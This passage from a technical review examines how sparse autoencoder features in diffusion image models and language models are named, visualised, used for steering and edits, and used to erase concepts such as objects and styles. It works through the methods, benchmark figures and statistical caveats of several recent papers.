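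To check the names, Surkov and colleagues measured their CLIP similarity to several sets of images. The average was 0.21 for images that activate the feature. For images made by switching the feature on under an empty prompt, which GPT-4o had not seen, it was 0.19. Random images give a floor of 0.12, and images generated from the names themselves give a ceiling of 0.25. Surkov and colleagues don't convert the scores into shares of this range, but the arithmetic is simple:

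$$\frac{0.21-0.12}{0.25-0.12}\approx 69\%, \qquad \frac{0.19-0.12}{0.25-0.12}\approx 54\%$$

The published scores have only two decimal places, so rounding alone could shift either share by up to eight percentage points. Even so, names based on a feature's activity describe the feature's effect much better than chance, though not as well as they describe the activity itself.

An average of 54% could mean every name fits moderately well, or that some fit perfectly and others not at all. The test may also underestimate the fit. In the published examples, the empty prompt alone produces what looks like a green and brown nature painting, and the blocks the experiment leaves unchanged still contribute to that scenery. A feature that added a perfect pair of glasses to it would probably score lower than a picture of glasses alone.

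With an empty prompt, features from up.0.0, the "detail" block, produce abstract pictures that look nothing like the images that activate them. The same features did better in a suitable picture. Surkov and colleagues strengthened and weakened the block's nine most active features for a prompt about a sloth professor at a barbecue. Six had the expected effect, including those for suit buttons, collars and the upper part of a tent. The three that didn't included a feature active on pavilions and one active on the right-hand side of the image. The researchers suspect that up.0.0 features need relevant features from other blocks to have an effect, and an empty prompt doesn't supply those.

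A name is only useful if the images that activate the feature have something in common. Surkov and colleagues measured this property, which they call specificity, by averaging the CLIP similarity between images that strongly activate the same feature. Specificity was 0.76 for SAE features and 0.65 for neurons. A unit active on both tigers and teapots would score low. But high specificity doesn't guarantee a correct name. If two properties usually appear together, the images look alike whichever one the feature tracks.

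The selection of activating images also depends on how the researcher ranks them. Surkov and colleagues rank images by the feature's average activation over all 256 positions. Suppose a button feature has an activation of 10 at four positions in one image and 0 elsewhere, and 0.5 at every position in another image. The averages are about 0.16 and 0.5, so the second image ranks higher, although the first has the clear buttons. Ranking by the highest activation at any position would reverse the order.

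A map of where a feature is active in a single picture can also be misleading. In the sloth picture, feature 2881 of down.2.1 is active on the tuxedo, which suggests the name "suit", but the images where it is most active suggest costumed characters in a festive scene. Feature 3119 is active on strings of lights, but the other images that activate it suggest party decorations in general.

### Strengthening and reversing a feature

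To see what a feature does in a picture that already activates it, Surkov and colleagues changed the block's contribution at each position in proportion to the feature's activation there:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\,s_{ij}\,f$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the feature's activation at position $(i,j)$ and $f$ is its decoder direction. Setting $\beta$ to −1 cancels the feature exactly. The sloth example uses −6 for down.2.1, which leaves a contribution of $s_{ij}-6s_{ij} = -5s_{ij}$. The paper describes this as turning the feature off, but it reverses the feature at five times its original strength. The tents' disappearance from the picture therefore doesn't show that they depended on the feature, because only cancelling the feature might have left them there.

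Applying a feature at negative strength can reveal an effect that its activating images don't show. In up.0.1, the "style" block, many features changed the picture in opposite ways at positive and negative strengths. One moved it between blue and orange, and another between light and shadow. An SAE activation is never negative, so the activating images illustrate only one end of such a range. A name based on them would therefore leave out what an editor can do with the feature at negative strength.

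The masked images given to GPT-4o also omit some effects of down.2.1 features, because these features, unlike those in up.0.1, change much of the picture outside the regions where they are active.

### Names from what a feature draws

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes a set of feature names made the other way round. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the app Paint with Ember, in which users paint concepts onto a canvas and SDXL Turbo turns them into a picture. The app uses an SAE with 10,240 features, also trained on down.2.1. On average, ten features are active at each position, but more can be active in a complicated part of the image than in a plain one.

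Goodfire generated three pictures for each feature by steering towards it with an empty prompt and different starting noise each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then named the feature based on the pictures. This method doesn't require searching a large collection of images. Using three noise samples also makes it easier to separate the feature's effect from whatever one sample happens to produce.

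This method fails for features that represent positions. Feature 770 is active only in the four corners of an image, and feature 6214 only along the top border. Both positions are obvious from a map of the feature's activity. But no picture depicts "the top border", so steering produces an image of something else, and Claude names that. Goodfire reports that the names and pictures for such features are often misleading or impossible to interpret.

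Other features have narrow effects. The dictionary contains one each for Munch's painting *The Scream*, the Bitcoin logo and the Oval Office. Goodfire had expected only general features this early in the network. When a prompt names a particular person, the block usually does use general face features, and later layers add the details that make the face recognisable.

Some features represent actions. Goodfire describes feature 4045 as putting one's hands on one's face in distress. When a user adds it to an animal, the animal makes the gesture with its own limbs instead of growing human hands. A monkey raises its paws to its face, a Minecraft character uses its block-shaped arms, and the face looks agitated in a way that suits the subject. Painting another feature between two animals makes them face each other and bare their teeth.

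A name based on what a feature draws from an empty prompt can miss what the feature does to a subject. For example, one feature draws a disembodied mouth when used alone, which suggests the name "mouth", but it opens a dragon's mouth when added to an image of a dragon. Images that activate the feature might suggest the action more easily, because they would show many different subjects opening their mouths.

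Some concepts need several features. Goodfire found none that represents a whole cat's head, only features for cats' eyes, close-ups of their faces, the fur around the face and so on. To group features, it puts an image's activations into a matrix $A$ with 256 rows, one per position, and 10,240 columns, one per feature. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates this as

$$A \approx WH$$

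where $W$ has 256 rows and $N$ columns, $H$ has $N$ rows and 10,240 columns, and neither contains negative numbers. Each of the $N$ factors is a weighted mixture of features, given by a row of $H$, and the matching column of $W$ gives its strength at each position. Between three and eight factors usually work best. With three, one picture divided into "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field".

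Painting with the "cat head" factor produced a cat's head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced an odd creature. That feature's name might therefore be accurate but not much help to someone who wants to draw a cat. Factors are also limited, because each one comes from a single image and the same features may combine differently in another. Positional features tended to dominate whole factors, which formed stripes along the borders, so Goodfire removed those features before computing the factors.

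### Searching for an input that activates a feature

The pictures in a dataset differ in many ways at once, so it can be hard to see which of their properties activates a feature. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski instead search for an input that makes the feature as active as possible. Researchers have long done this for image classifiers by adjusting the pixels of a picture. The new method, latent visualization by optimization (LVO), adjusts the compressed latent that a diffusion model denoises. It works as follows:

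1. Find the denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 most active, and choose up to three of them. Repeat the remaining stages separately for each.
2. Generate a starting image while steering towards the feature, and encode it as a latent $z$.
3. Add the amount of noise that belongs to the chosen step, with a fresh noise sample each time.
4. Run the U-Net on the result, measure the feature's activation, and change $z$ slightly in the direction that increases it.
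5. After 100 such changes, decode $z$ into an image.

Maximising the activation alone tends to produce fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person. LVO therefore weakens the high-frequency part of each change, and shifts, rotates and rescales the latent a little before every run. Two penalties also keep the latent within the range that the image decoder can handle:

$$\mathrm{mean}\big(\max(0,\,|z|-3)^2\big), \qquad |\mathrm{mean}(z)| + |\mathrm{sd}(z)-1|$$

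The first applies only to values beyond ±3, and the second keeps the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1. Each feature takes about a minute on one graphics card.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested LVO on one layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. The clearest result was for feature 9984. The dataset images that activated it shared no object or texture, and the steered images were patterns of grey and beige strokes with no consistent direction. LVO produced colourful strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at every chosen step and from different starting noise. The researchers then looked at the dataset images again and saw that they were all composed along the same diagonal.

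An LVO image is stronger evidence of what activates a feature than a set of dataset images. A dataset image may contain diagonal strokes but activate the feature for another reason. LVO changes the input and keeps only changes that raise the activation, so the diagonal strokes, or something that comes with them, must help cause it. The result doesn't show whether the feature produces diagonal compositions, and the steered images here suggest that it doesn't do so by itself.

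The method depends partly on steering. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise, the result was noise for every feature they tried. The starting image could therefore influence the result, although the one for feature 9984 contained no diagonal, so it can't have been the source of the diagonal in the result. For feature 10331, LVO drew a human figure at two of the three chosen steps, and at the third it produced plain images that resembled the starting image.

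The optimised activations also exceed the normal range. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, whereas its highest activation during ordinary generation was between 3 and 4. An input that extreme could activate the feature for reasons that never arise in practice, though the agreement with the dataset images makes this less likely for the diagonal.

The larger weakness is that people judged everything by eye. The researchers chose the settings that gave the clearest pictures in a sample of 30 features. For some stages, such as adding noise, neither option was consistently better, so they tried both for each feature and kept the better-looking result. Feature 14 first produced a muddy texture and then, with different penalties, recognisable cables. The second picture is probably right, because cables also appear in the images that activate this feature. But choosing the clearest pictures will make features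 look easier to interpret than they are. It's also unclear how well the method would work in other layers or models.

### From a name to a feature

A user who wants to turn a dress red has the opposite problem, because they can name the change but still need to find the feature for it. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches a dictionary for the right feature using only the image patches that activate each one, then tests whether that feature's decoder direction makes the requested change. The experiment therefore measures how well activation-based descriptions predict a feature's effects.

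For each feature, D-Scope finds the 64 images with the highest activation at any position and cuts out the patch around that position. An image encoder called SigLIP 2, which like CLIP places pictures and texts in a shared space, turns each patch $P_{ij}$ into a vector $E(P_{ij})$. With $a_{ij}$ as the activation and $\nu$ as the operation that scales a vector to length 1, the feature's summary is

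$$v_i = \nu\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\,\nu\big(E(P_{ij})\big)\Big)$$

A direct search picks the feature whose summary is closest to the vector for "red dress", which can be a feature for dresses of any colour. A contrastive search first subtracts the vector for "dress". Suppose, for simplicity, that the space has one axis for dresses and one for redness, and that "dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). In a direct search, a dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a red feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the search picks the dress feature. The difference between the two texts is (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) when scaled to unit length. A contrastive search therefore picks the red feature, which scores 0.95, over the dress feature, which scores −0.32.

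Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, varying the layer, the SAE type and the treatment of its input. Many of the SAEs contained few features that anyone could describe from activating images. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in its layer, but only 1.5% of its features were active during a check of 256,000 activation vectors. Only 0.5% of a sample of its features had the 64 activating images that the activation-based method requires, so the method could not describe the rest.

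The editing benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 target descriptions such as "red dress" or "wooden table" each used in ten contexts. At every denoising step, the researchers added the chosen decoder direction only within the target object's outline. They scored each edit by how much it increased the SigLIP 2 similarity between that region and the target description.

For comparison, they built a "dense" direction for each case by generating the target image from a suitable prompt and taking the difference between its activations and those of the original image. D-Scope does not use the target image. The table gives the average gains in thousandths. The SANA results reuse dictionaries trained on SANA-Sprint, the one-step version of SANA.

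| Generator | Direct search | Contrastive search | Contrastive search, best SAE | Dense direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 34.8 |

With the best SAE, a single feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain. Averaged over the 15 SAEs tested for each generator, it achieved 79%, 69% and 82%. So features chosen for what activates them often have the matching effect.

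These percentages may overstate the effect of the directions. For every case, Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest gain on the same measure they use as the result. Choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the direction is useless. If each of five strengths changed the score at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 thousandths, the best of the five would average about 12 thousandths. The benchmark table has no random direction for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from this selection.

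The dense direction appears to have had the same advantage, but this doesn't cancel out when one gain is divided by the other. If the true gains were 20 for the feature and 30 for the dense direction, the ratio would be 67%, and adding 10 to both would raise it to 75%. SigLIP 2 is also used in both choosing the feature and scoring the edit, so any consistent errors it makes could favour D-Scope. Gains should be smaller with a single fixed strength.

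The benchmark also measured unwanted changes outside the target region, using LPIPS. Compared with the direct search, the contrastive search increased these changes for all 15 SAEs in SANA but reduced them for 14 of the 15 in Nitro-1-PixArt. According to the researchers, this is because the search uses the patches that activate a feature, whereas side effects depend on what the feature's decoder direction adds to the model. In one example, doubling a feature's strength didn't make a dress redder but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

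### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates the two roles more formally for language models. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text the model receives, while output features have a clear effect on the text it produces. The paper scores every feature on both roles.

Both scores use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that the feature's decoder direction most favours. To find them, Arad and colleagues multiply the direction by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word predictions. Let $T$ be the set of tokens on which the feature is most active in a large collection of text. The input score is the share of these that also appear in $\ell$:

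$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T\cap\ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience,". They take the token from $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

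If the best token is near the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.8, $P$ is about 0.8. If it's halfway down with a probability of one in a million, $P$ is almost zero.

In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Input scores were highest in the early layers and output scores in the late ones.

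The input score measures agreement between the words a feature is active on and the words it makes more likely. A feature that is active on "brown" and makes "hair" more likely would score 0, even though its activity has a clear pattern. Low agreement is natural in a model that uses one word to predict the next.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE results previously published for the AxBench benchmark, but their own results were already better than the published ones before filtering. The strictest filter raised their unfiltered score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (about 1.2).

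*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) makes the same distinction using only the SAE's weights. In the language model Llama 3.1, the encoder weights of many features in early layers match particular input words. The decoder weights of these early features seldom match any output words, but more than half the features in the last layer have decoder weights that do. In Gemma 2, which uses the same word vectors for input and output, the two kinds of weights give similar results.

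Neither pattern carries over directly to image generators. A language model takes one word and predicts another, while a denoiser takes a noisy picture and estimates a clean version of it. If a feature is active on a half-formed collar and helps to complete it, the same name describes both what activates the feature and what it does. This may be why names based on activations describe effects fairly well in down.2.1 and D-Scope. The denoising step matters as well as the layer. A feature whose activations outline dogs in the last steps, but which can no longer make the model draw them, behaves like an input feature.

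### When each description is more informative

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of description on language models. For the input test, an AI model used a feature's description to write some sentences that should activate the feature and others that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group produced higher activations. For the output test, the researchers steered the model with the feature and with two random others, and an AI judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

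Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, and those based on effects did better on the output test. For one set of Gemma 2 features, activation-based descriptions passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for the two kinds of effect-based description. Combining the evidence improved results on both tests by 6 to 10% over the best single method.

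Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The activation-based and effect-based descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the effect-based description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature was active on text about business competition and made words about war more likely, which fits phrases such as "trade war". For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

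Effect-based descriptions also help with features that seem dead. The researchers wrote prompts using words that these features would promote, which activated 62% of the apparently dead features in one part of Gemma 2 but only 9% in another. A similar approach might work for the features that D-Scope has to leave out, since anyone can switch on a feature without first finding images that activate it.

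In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of evidence contributes for images. They studied image encoders, which turn existing pictures into vectors, and used a separate network to turn the edited vectors back into pictures. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, evidence about a feature and asked it which of two new photographs activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the encoder DINOv3, on photographs of birds and on ImageNet.

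| Evidence | Birds | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Activating images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Activating images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Activating images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding edited pictures improved the answers in seven of the eight combinations of encoder and dataset, but by less than three percentage points, and made them worse on ImageNet with DINOv3. Images with low activation usually helped much more than edited pictures, but the task was to predict activation, which favours evidence about activation. Edited pictures helped most when two features were active in the same places, for example when one represented the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

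The written descriptions did worse than the activating images in every case, even though the same AI model had written them from such images, so turning a set of pictures into a short phrase apparently loses some information. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a way to combine the evidence before writing a description. The method adds a feature inside the vision part of an image-describing model while the model processes either a blank image or images that already activate the feature, and then has the model describe the image.

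The activation-based description is more informative for recognising content. Xu and colleagues use a single feature to flag nudity in generated pictures, which works as long as the feature is active on the right images, regardless of what it would make the model draw. Activations are also a better guide to positional features, which don't produce any particular content, and to features in the last denoising steps, which can have little effect on the image.

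For editing, a feature's effect matters more than the images that activate it, which are best used to list candidates. Each candidate should then be tested at moderate strength on the kind of picture the user wants to edit, because with an empty prompt the up.0.0 features look meaningless and an action shows up only as a body part. "Changes the collar of someone wearing a suit" is a clumsier name than "collar", but it gives the user a better idea of when the feature will work.

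## Adding, transferring and erasing features

A feature that is active wherever a picture shows a certain object, such as a dog, can often be used to add that object, but removing the object is harder. Adding worked for many of the features that D-Scope chose by the patches that activated them. In a GAN, setting the 20 units that best matched trees to zero left almost half of the tree pixels in place, and attempts to erase objects with SAE features have often ruined the picture.

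Features also fail to activate on some of the content they are named for. Surkov and colleagues took each named feature in down.2.1, found the 100 prompts closest in meaning to its name, and generated pictures from them. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Wrong names and pictures that didn't match the prompt may explain part of the shortfall. Still, suppressing a feature can't remove an object from a picture in which the feature was never active.

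### Two ways to intervene

Suppose an SAE rebuilds an activation vector $h$ as $\hat h$, and feature $i$ has activation $s_i$ and decoder direction $f_i$. The simpler intervention adds a multiple of the direction to the original activation:

$$h' = h + a f_i$$

A positive $a$ adds the concept and a negative $a$ subtracts it. Setting $a=-s_i$ cancels the feature exactly.

The alternative is to multiply the feature's activation by some number $m$, leave the other activations alone, and decode the result:

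$$h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s' + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad s'_i = m\,s_i$$

With $e = h-\hat h$ as the reconstruction error, this equals

$$h' = h + (m-1)\,s_i f_i - e$$

Multiplying a feature's activation $s_i$ by $m$ and decoding has the same effect as adding $(m-1)s_i f_i$ to $h$, except that decoding also discards the reconstruction error $e$. For example, suppose $h$ is (4, 3) and the SAE reconstructs it as (4, 2), with a cat feature supplying the 4. Subtracting the cat feature's contribution from $h$ gives (0, 3). Setting the feature to zero and decoding gives (0, 2), because the error (0, 1), which is unrelated to cats, is lost too. Adding $e$ back after decoding, as Daujotas did with CLIP embeddings, makes the two interventions identical.

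### Moving features from one picture to another

RIEBench, the editing benchmark of Surkov and colleagues, tests whether SAE features carry the difference between two pictures. Each test works as follows:

1. Take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes, and generate both pictures from the same noise with four-step SDXL Turbo.
2. Outline the bunny and the pig with a segmentation model, Grounded SAM2.
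3. Average each feature's activation inside each outline, and rank the features of all four SAEs by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny.
4. Generate the bunny picture again, adding the top pig features where the pig was and subtracting the top bunny features inside the bunny's outline.

The prompts come from PIEBench, a benchmark for editing images with prompts. They cover nine types of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing the content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Surkov and colleagues inspected the first 50 examples of each type and kept those with correct pictures and outlines, which left 296 examples, with 20 to 47 per type.

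For eight of the nine types of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt, as measured by CLIP, than two alternatives did at the same LPIPS distance from the original. One alternative moves neurons instead of features, and each block has 51,200 neurons. The other, plain activation steering, skips the SAE and moves the block's entire contribution from one outline to the other. Most of the features selected for editing objects came from up.0.0, and most of those for colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1.

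Deleting objects worked less well than the other edits. The researchers subtracted the features typical of the object and added those typical of its surroundings, all within the object's outline, but the object often moved to another part of the picture. The prompt still named the object, and the edit did not stop the model from drawing it outside the outline. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the features.

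Plain steering was also highly effective. As Surkov and colleagues moved more SAE features at normal strength, the results approached those of steering, as expected, because all the features together add up to the block's contribution minus the reconstruction error $e$. The advantage of the SAE is that an editor can move only part of that contribution.

A single edit in RIEBench can move 160 features, and the procedure selects them using a picture that already shows the desired result, so the benchmark doesn't test whether one named feature controls one concept.

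### Erasing objects and styles

*SAeUron* (2025) uses SAE features to stop Stable Diffusion 1.5 from drawing a chosen object or style. Its SAEs have 20,480 features each, with one SAE for a block that mainly affects objects and another for a block that mainly affects style. To find the features for a concept $c$, the method collects activations from pictures with the concept ($D_c$) and without it ($D_{\neg c}$). With $\mu_i(t,D)$ as the average activation of feature $i$ at denoising step $t$, the score is

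$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(t,D_{\neg c})}$$

If a feature supplies 3% of the total activation in cat pictures and 0.2% in the others, its score for cats is the difference, 0.028. Dividing by the totals keeps features that are active on everything from dominating the ranking. The method selects one feature per style at each step and an average of 1.9 per object.

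During generation, whenever a selected feature exceeds its average activation over the whole collection, SAeUron replaces its activation with

$$s'_i = \gamma\,\mu_i(t,D_c)\,s_i$$

where the multiplier $\gamma$ is negative. This does much more than switch the feature off. Suppose a cat feature averages 1.5 on cat pictures and has an activation of 1.5 at some position. With $\gamma=-20$, the new value is −20 × 1.5 × 1.5 = −45, or 30 times the original activation in the opposite direction.

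The usual test of erasure is UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects, 50 styles and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them. Image classifiers are used to measure how often the erased concept is no longer recognisable, how often other concepts of the same kind still are, and how often concepts of the other kind still are (styles when the target is an object). SAeUron scored 96.8%, 98.7% and 98.1% on these measures when erasing styles, with a multiplier of −1 throughout. Objects needed multipliers from −1 to −30, and its scores were lower, at 84.2%, 90.1% and 76.8%.

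The method also depends on the SAE's training data. With an SAE trained on only half of the styles, erasure succeeded 99.8% of the time for those styles but 51% for the rest.

One reason objects are difficult is that an SAE may spread an object over several features. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, tie each concept to a single feature. They start from a trained SAE, assign each concept its highest-scoring feature, and continue training with labels taken from the prompts. If $v_c$ is the value of the assigned feature before TopK, each picture that contains the concept adds this term to the loss:

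$$\log\big(1+e^{-v_c}\big)$$

The term is 0.69 when $v_c$ is 0 and 0.02 when $v_c$ is 4, so training pushes the feature assigned to a concept to activate strongly whenever that concept is present. Two other terms discourage object features from rising and falling with style features and keep activations sparse. For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040.

On UnlearnCanvas objects, SAEmnesia outperformed the researchers' own run of SAeUron on erasure (94.7% vs. 87.2%), retention of other objects (91.4% vs. 85.6%) and retention of styles (88.5% vs. 74.1%). It is also simpler to tune because it uses one feature per concept. The researchers had to try only seven multipliers for each object, whereas SAeUron's search covered 210 combinations of multiplier and number of features.

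How much SAEmnesia improves on SAeUron is uncertain because published results for SAeUron vary widely. In a later comparison, *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAeUron erased 78.8% of objects but retained over 95% of both other objects and styles. These three scores average 90.0%, compared with 82.3% in the SAEmnesia paper, which reduces SAEmnesia's lead from 9.2 points to 1.5.

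SAEmnesia also ties concepts to features less closely than intended. Cats and dogs still shared the same most active feature at ten denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron. Side effects also accumulate when several objects are erased. After SAEmnesia erased nine objects together, the classifiers recognised the retained concepts only 60.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for SAeUron. Both methods erase objects much less reliably when someone deliberately tries to bring the object back, although SAEmnesia resists these attempts better.

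Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, lets a concept use several features but trains the SAE to activate in a different pattern for each concept. Its largest gain was in erasing a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and cartoons of other subjects. It averaged 94.5% on that task, compared with 56.9% for SAeUron and 65.7% for the best earlier method.

### Using features only to find the object

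UnlearnCanvas counts an object as erased when a classifier no longer recognises it, so a grey smear counts as a success. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) checked the pictures for visible damage. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, an AI model that answers questions about images, to reject pictures that had a large blob that broke with the surrounding style, were mostly one flat colour, or showed a faint silhouette on a flat background. It rejected 2% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 57% after erasure with SAeUron and 49.8% after erasure with SAEmnesia.

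They then used the same features only to locate the object. Their method, patch embedding replacement (PER), has three stages:

1. Mark every position where a feature for the concept exceeds its average activation.
2. Also mark the positions next to those.
3. Overwrite the activation vector at each marked position $p$ with the vector from a randomly chosen unmarked position $q$ in the same layer and step, so that $h'_p = h_q$.

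The method uses no decoder direction and has no multiplier to tune. If the features mark every position, leaving nothing to copy, it uses random noise instead.

Cassano and colleagues also tried a G-SAE, a supervised design that they adapted from language models, and the SAE that Surkov and colleagues trained on up.0.1 in SDXL Turbo. With both, they steer by adding a negative multiple of the decoder direction at the marked positions, without decoding. (The published formula subtracts a negative multiple, which would strengthen the concept, so one of the signs is presumably a mistake.) The table gives percentages of pictures.

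| SAE | Object erased, steering | Object erased, PER | Artifacts, steering | Artifacts, PER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAeUron | 87.2 | 85.4 | 57.0 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7 | 91.4 | 49.8 | 15.5 |
| G-SAE | 78.1 | 94.0 | 43.1 | 22.5 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 13.9 | 14.4 | 61.0 | 8.0 |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, PER removed most of the artifacts but erased slightly fewer objects. For G-SAE, it reduced artifacts and erased more objects. PER also did less damage than steering to pictures of retained objects, which were not supposed to change. With SAeUron's features, the Fréchet Inception Distance for these pictures fell from 50.6 to 34.9.

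On SDXL Turbo, neither steering nor PER had a detectable effect on the objects it was meant to erase. With steering, the classifier failed to recognise 13.9% of the objects that were supposed to disappear and 14.5% of those that were supposed to stay. With PER, the figures were 14.4% and 13.9%. Most of these errors probably occurred because the classifier was trained for another model's pictures. PER damaged the pictures less than steering did. The lack of a detectable effect on the target may be because up.0.1 is the "style" block, and other blocks determine which object appears.

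The difference between SAEmnesia and PER was larger in human judgments than in Qwen's. Eighteen annotators judged 150 pictures and, by majority vote, found artifacts in none of the unedited pictures, 90.7% of SAEmnesia's and 10.0% of PER's. Qwen's figures for the same pictures were 10.0%, 39.5% and 14.0%. In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of pictures and gave 1,183 judgments. They preferred PER in 885 and SAEmnesia in 42, and rated both pictures bad in 231 and both good in 25.

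The gain also varied by object. With SAeUron's features, PER cut the artifact rate for birds from 98.0% to 3.9%, for bears from 74.5% to 5.9%, and for cats from 88.2% to 27.5%. For dogs it fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. That's plausible, because a feature that marked nearly the whole picture would leave few clean patches to copy. But they don't report each object's detection accuracy alongside its artifact rate, which would test the explanation.

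PER also reduced artifacts outside the benchmark's painted styles. When the researchers used SAEmnesia to remove nudity from photorealistic images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, PER reduced the artifact rate from 98% to 39.7%.

In a comparison using SAEmnesia's features, copying from random positions erased 77.8% of objects, while copying from the nearest unmarked position erased only 59.5%, probably because patches near the object still contain traces of it. Each copied vector is a normal activation, but it can end up where it doesn't fit, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a meadow. This may be why PER still produces about eight times as many artifacts as the unedited model.

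### How much of the damage comes from the multiplier

Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features are "not inherently suitable as control knobs", but their measurements support only the narrower conclusion that strong negative steering pushes activations far outside their normal range. At each method's median multiplier, 27.6% of individual activation values for SAeUron and 28% for SAEmnesia fell outside the range found in unedited pictures. Activation vectors normally have a length of around 100, but some steered ones reached 1,000. In the U-Net bottleneck, long random vectors quickly ruined pictures of faces, so a vector ten times the normal length might well damage the picture whatever its direction.

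The sign of an edit matters as well as its size. In the SAE's representation, ordinary activations never contain a negative amount of a cat feature, so later layers have not been trained to handle a value such as −30. Adding a feature at moderate strength stays closer to ordinary generation.

SAEmnesia and SAeUron have similar artifact rates, although their average multipliers for objects are −6.6 and −21.25. The multipliers make the interventions look more different than they are. In the formula for $s'_i$, the multiplier applies to the product of a feature's average and current activations, so a feature whose activations are twice as large gets four times the push from the same multiplier. A multiplier of −6.6 therefore gives about the same push as −21.25 if the activations are 1.8 times as large. SAEmnesia's training is designed to make the assigned features more active, so the pushes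 may well be similar, and the nearly equal shares of out-of-range values suggest that they are.

The same caution applies to G-SAE. Its multipliers run only from −1 to −5, yet 43.1% of its pictures had artifacts. G-SAE uses the additive formula, which doesn't scale the multipliers by the feature's activation, so they can't be compared directly with SAeUron's. The intervention was not small, since it left 99.5% of the steered vectors with lengths outside the normal range.

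In the example of erasing horses, weak steering left the horse in the picture and strong steering ruined the picture, so reducing the multiplier is not enough to solve the problem. If the feature fully controlled whether a horse appeared, cancelling it would remove the horse without the need to push it far below zero. The horse must therefore also depend on something that weak steering leaves in place. This could be another feature, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, or a later block that receives the word "horse" from the prompt again.

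Neighbouring positions also help explain the need for extreme multipliers. Cassano and colleagues ran PER without its second stage, so that it replaced only the positions where SAeUron's features were active. This removed everything at those positions, including the feature, but erased the object only 49.1% of the time. Replacing the surrounding positions as well raised this to 85.4%. If replacing the entire vector at the marked positions often isn't enough, cancelling one feature there can't be expected to do better. The multipliers may be extreme largely because the intervention covers too small an area, and extra force at the marked positions has to make up for what the neighbours still contain.

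Steering and PER differ in more than whether they use a decoder direction. PER also covers a wider area, discards the whole activation vector and keeps activations at a normal size. A fairer comparison would steer over the same widened area, keep vector lengths within the normal range and include random directions of equal strength. It would also include setting the feature to zero, which none of the four sets of multipliers contained.

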